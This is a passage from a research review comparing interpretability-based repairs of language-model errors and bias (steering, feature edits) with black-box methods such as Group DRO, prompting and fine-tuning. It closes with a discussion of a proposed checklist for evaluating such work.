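This comparison is the most direct evidence that an explanation-based pipeline can outperform group-robust training, but the methods were not tuned equally. Group DRO and DFR each had one setting to adjust, so finding their best configuration was faster. The explanation-based methods had more settings, and some of their advantage may come from the additional search. Group DRO still took more computation than ordinary training.

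### Which comparison each study made

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Sandhu and colleagues | Both | Diagnosed heads with random heads, and the repair with VCD |
| Hase and colleagues | Site | Traced layers with other layers |
| SHIFT | Both | Features chosen by a person with features chosen using labels, and the repair with training on balanced data |
| Hate-speech study | Pipeline | Attribution penalties with existing methods of reducing bias |
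| Karvonen and Marks | Pipeline | Prompts and an edit with prompts alone |
| Wu and colleagues | Pipeline | Steering with prompting and fine-tuning |
| Arad and colleagues | Site | Selected features with random ones |
| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* | Site | Selected features with all features |
| *From Input to Output* | Site | Two ways of selecting features |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | Both | Selected features with random ones, and steering with prompting |
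| Wan and colleagues | Pipeline | An internal contrast with VCD and similar methods |
| *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* | Pipeline | Explanation-based correction with Group DRO and DFR |

Wu and colleagues came closest to comparing pipelines on equal terms, since they gave the trained methods the same examples and tuned each method separately. But they were adding concepts, so their experiment had no error to diagnose.

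### When a diagnosis is worth the effort

A developer who already knows the cause of a problem and has labelled examples should probably start with a black-box method. For example, if a classifier relies on gender and a few hundred balanced biographies are available, retraining the last layer is quick, and a diagnosis would add little.

Group DRO needs group labels, which developers can't supply if they don't know which feature the model is relying on. Some methods infer the groups from the model's errors or by clustering its internal states, but a developer can't tell from a numbered cluster what went wrong. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) expresses each shortcut it discovers as a readable rule, which the developer can inspect and then use as a group label for ordinary debiasing. This may be the most practical use of a diagnosis, because the developer learns what data to collect and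 can leave the repair to a well-tested method.

Access to the model often determines which mitigation to use. A customer who can only send text to a model can rewrite prompts and filter answers, but can't use VCD, which needs logits, or steering, which needs activations. Someone with the weights can choose between fine-tuning and an internal repair, and should try both if the error is serious.

Neither interpretability-based nor black-box mitigation clearly has fewer side effects. In AxBench, increasing the steering strength made models worse at following instructions with every steering method. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to withdraw, but fine-tuning changes them and can also do damage. The hiring edit barely lowered Mistral's MMLU score but lowered Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7 points, so a developer has to measure the damage separately for each model.

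Internal repairs are most promising for new kinds of input. In the hiring study, the prompts stopped reducing bias when a company description was added, while internal edits using directions from synthetic data still worked on real résumés. However, Karvonen and Marks cite another 2025 study in which removing a representation of race from Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B cut bias by only about half and generalised poorly to new prompt templates. Developers therefore have to test internal repairs on new prompts, as they would instructions.

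### The largest closed models

Companies have published little about whether they choose repairs for their largest models in this way. Outside researchers mostly can't try it, because they don't have the weights or activations. Karvonen and Marks could test only prompting on GPT-4o (2024), Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). All three developed race gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the models to be highly selective. The models never mentioned race or gender in their written reasoning.

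The companies that build closed models can inspect the internals of their own models. Orgad and colleagues note that Anthropic analysed internal activations during a safety audit of Claude in 2025. Anthropic also published a case study in 2024 on steering features to reduce social biases, which Wu and colleagues cite as evidence that stronger steering harms a model's other abilities. These publications show that the tools work on large closed models, but not how often a diagnosis determines the fix that customers receive, or whether that fix works better than further fine-tuning.

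### A proposed standard

Orgad and colleagues offer a checklist for making interpretability research useful to people outside the field:

1. Define a specific problem to solve.
2. Identify who will act on the findings.
3. Propose concrete actions.
4. Carry out the action and demonstrate its effects.
5. Test it in realistic settings, with large models and data that isn't synthetic.
6. Judge it by whether it beats prompting and fine-tuning, generalises, leaves other abilities intact and gives its audience a useful explanation.

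Karvonen and Marks do well by this standard. They tested a clear problem on real résumés and several models, and they measured the damage, but they had no fine-tuning baseline. Most of the replies to AxBench have weaker baselines because they mainly compare ways of choosing features. Orgad and colleagues call this sort of evaluation "grading on a curve".

The checklist would be stricter if it required equal data and tuning for the methods being compared. Without that condition, a repair trained on thousands of examples could pass by beating a prompt that someone wrote in a minute. The checklist also omits a comparison with random sites, although the accompanying discussion includes the question of whether the chosen component explains the behaviour better than alternatives would.

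Orgad and colleagues prefer a standard based on what people need from a model, which includes both safety and performance. They are responding to researchers who think that safety is the only practical goal worth pursuing and that using interpretability to improve performance could make AI more dangerous. Others doubt that interpretability can beat simpler methods at all, and Orgad and colleagues reply that the way to find out is to compare it with outside baselines.

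The third objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful, so researchers should be free to follow their curiosity. Orgad and colleagues agree that curiosity-driven work is necessary and don't ask every paper to pass the checklist. The 2021 description of MLP blocks as memories, for example, came with no particular recommendation for action, but researchers later used it to develop methods for editing facts.
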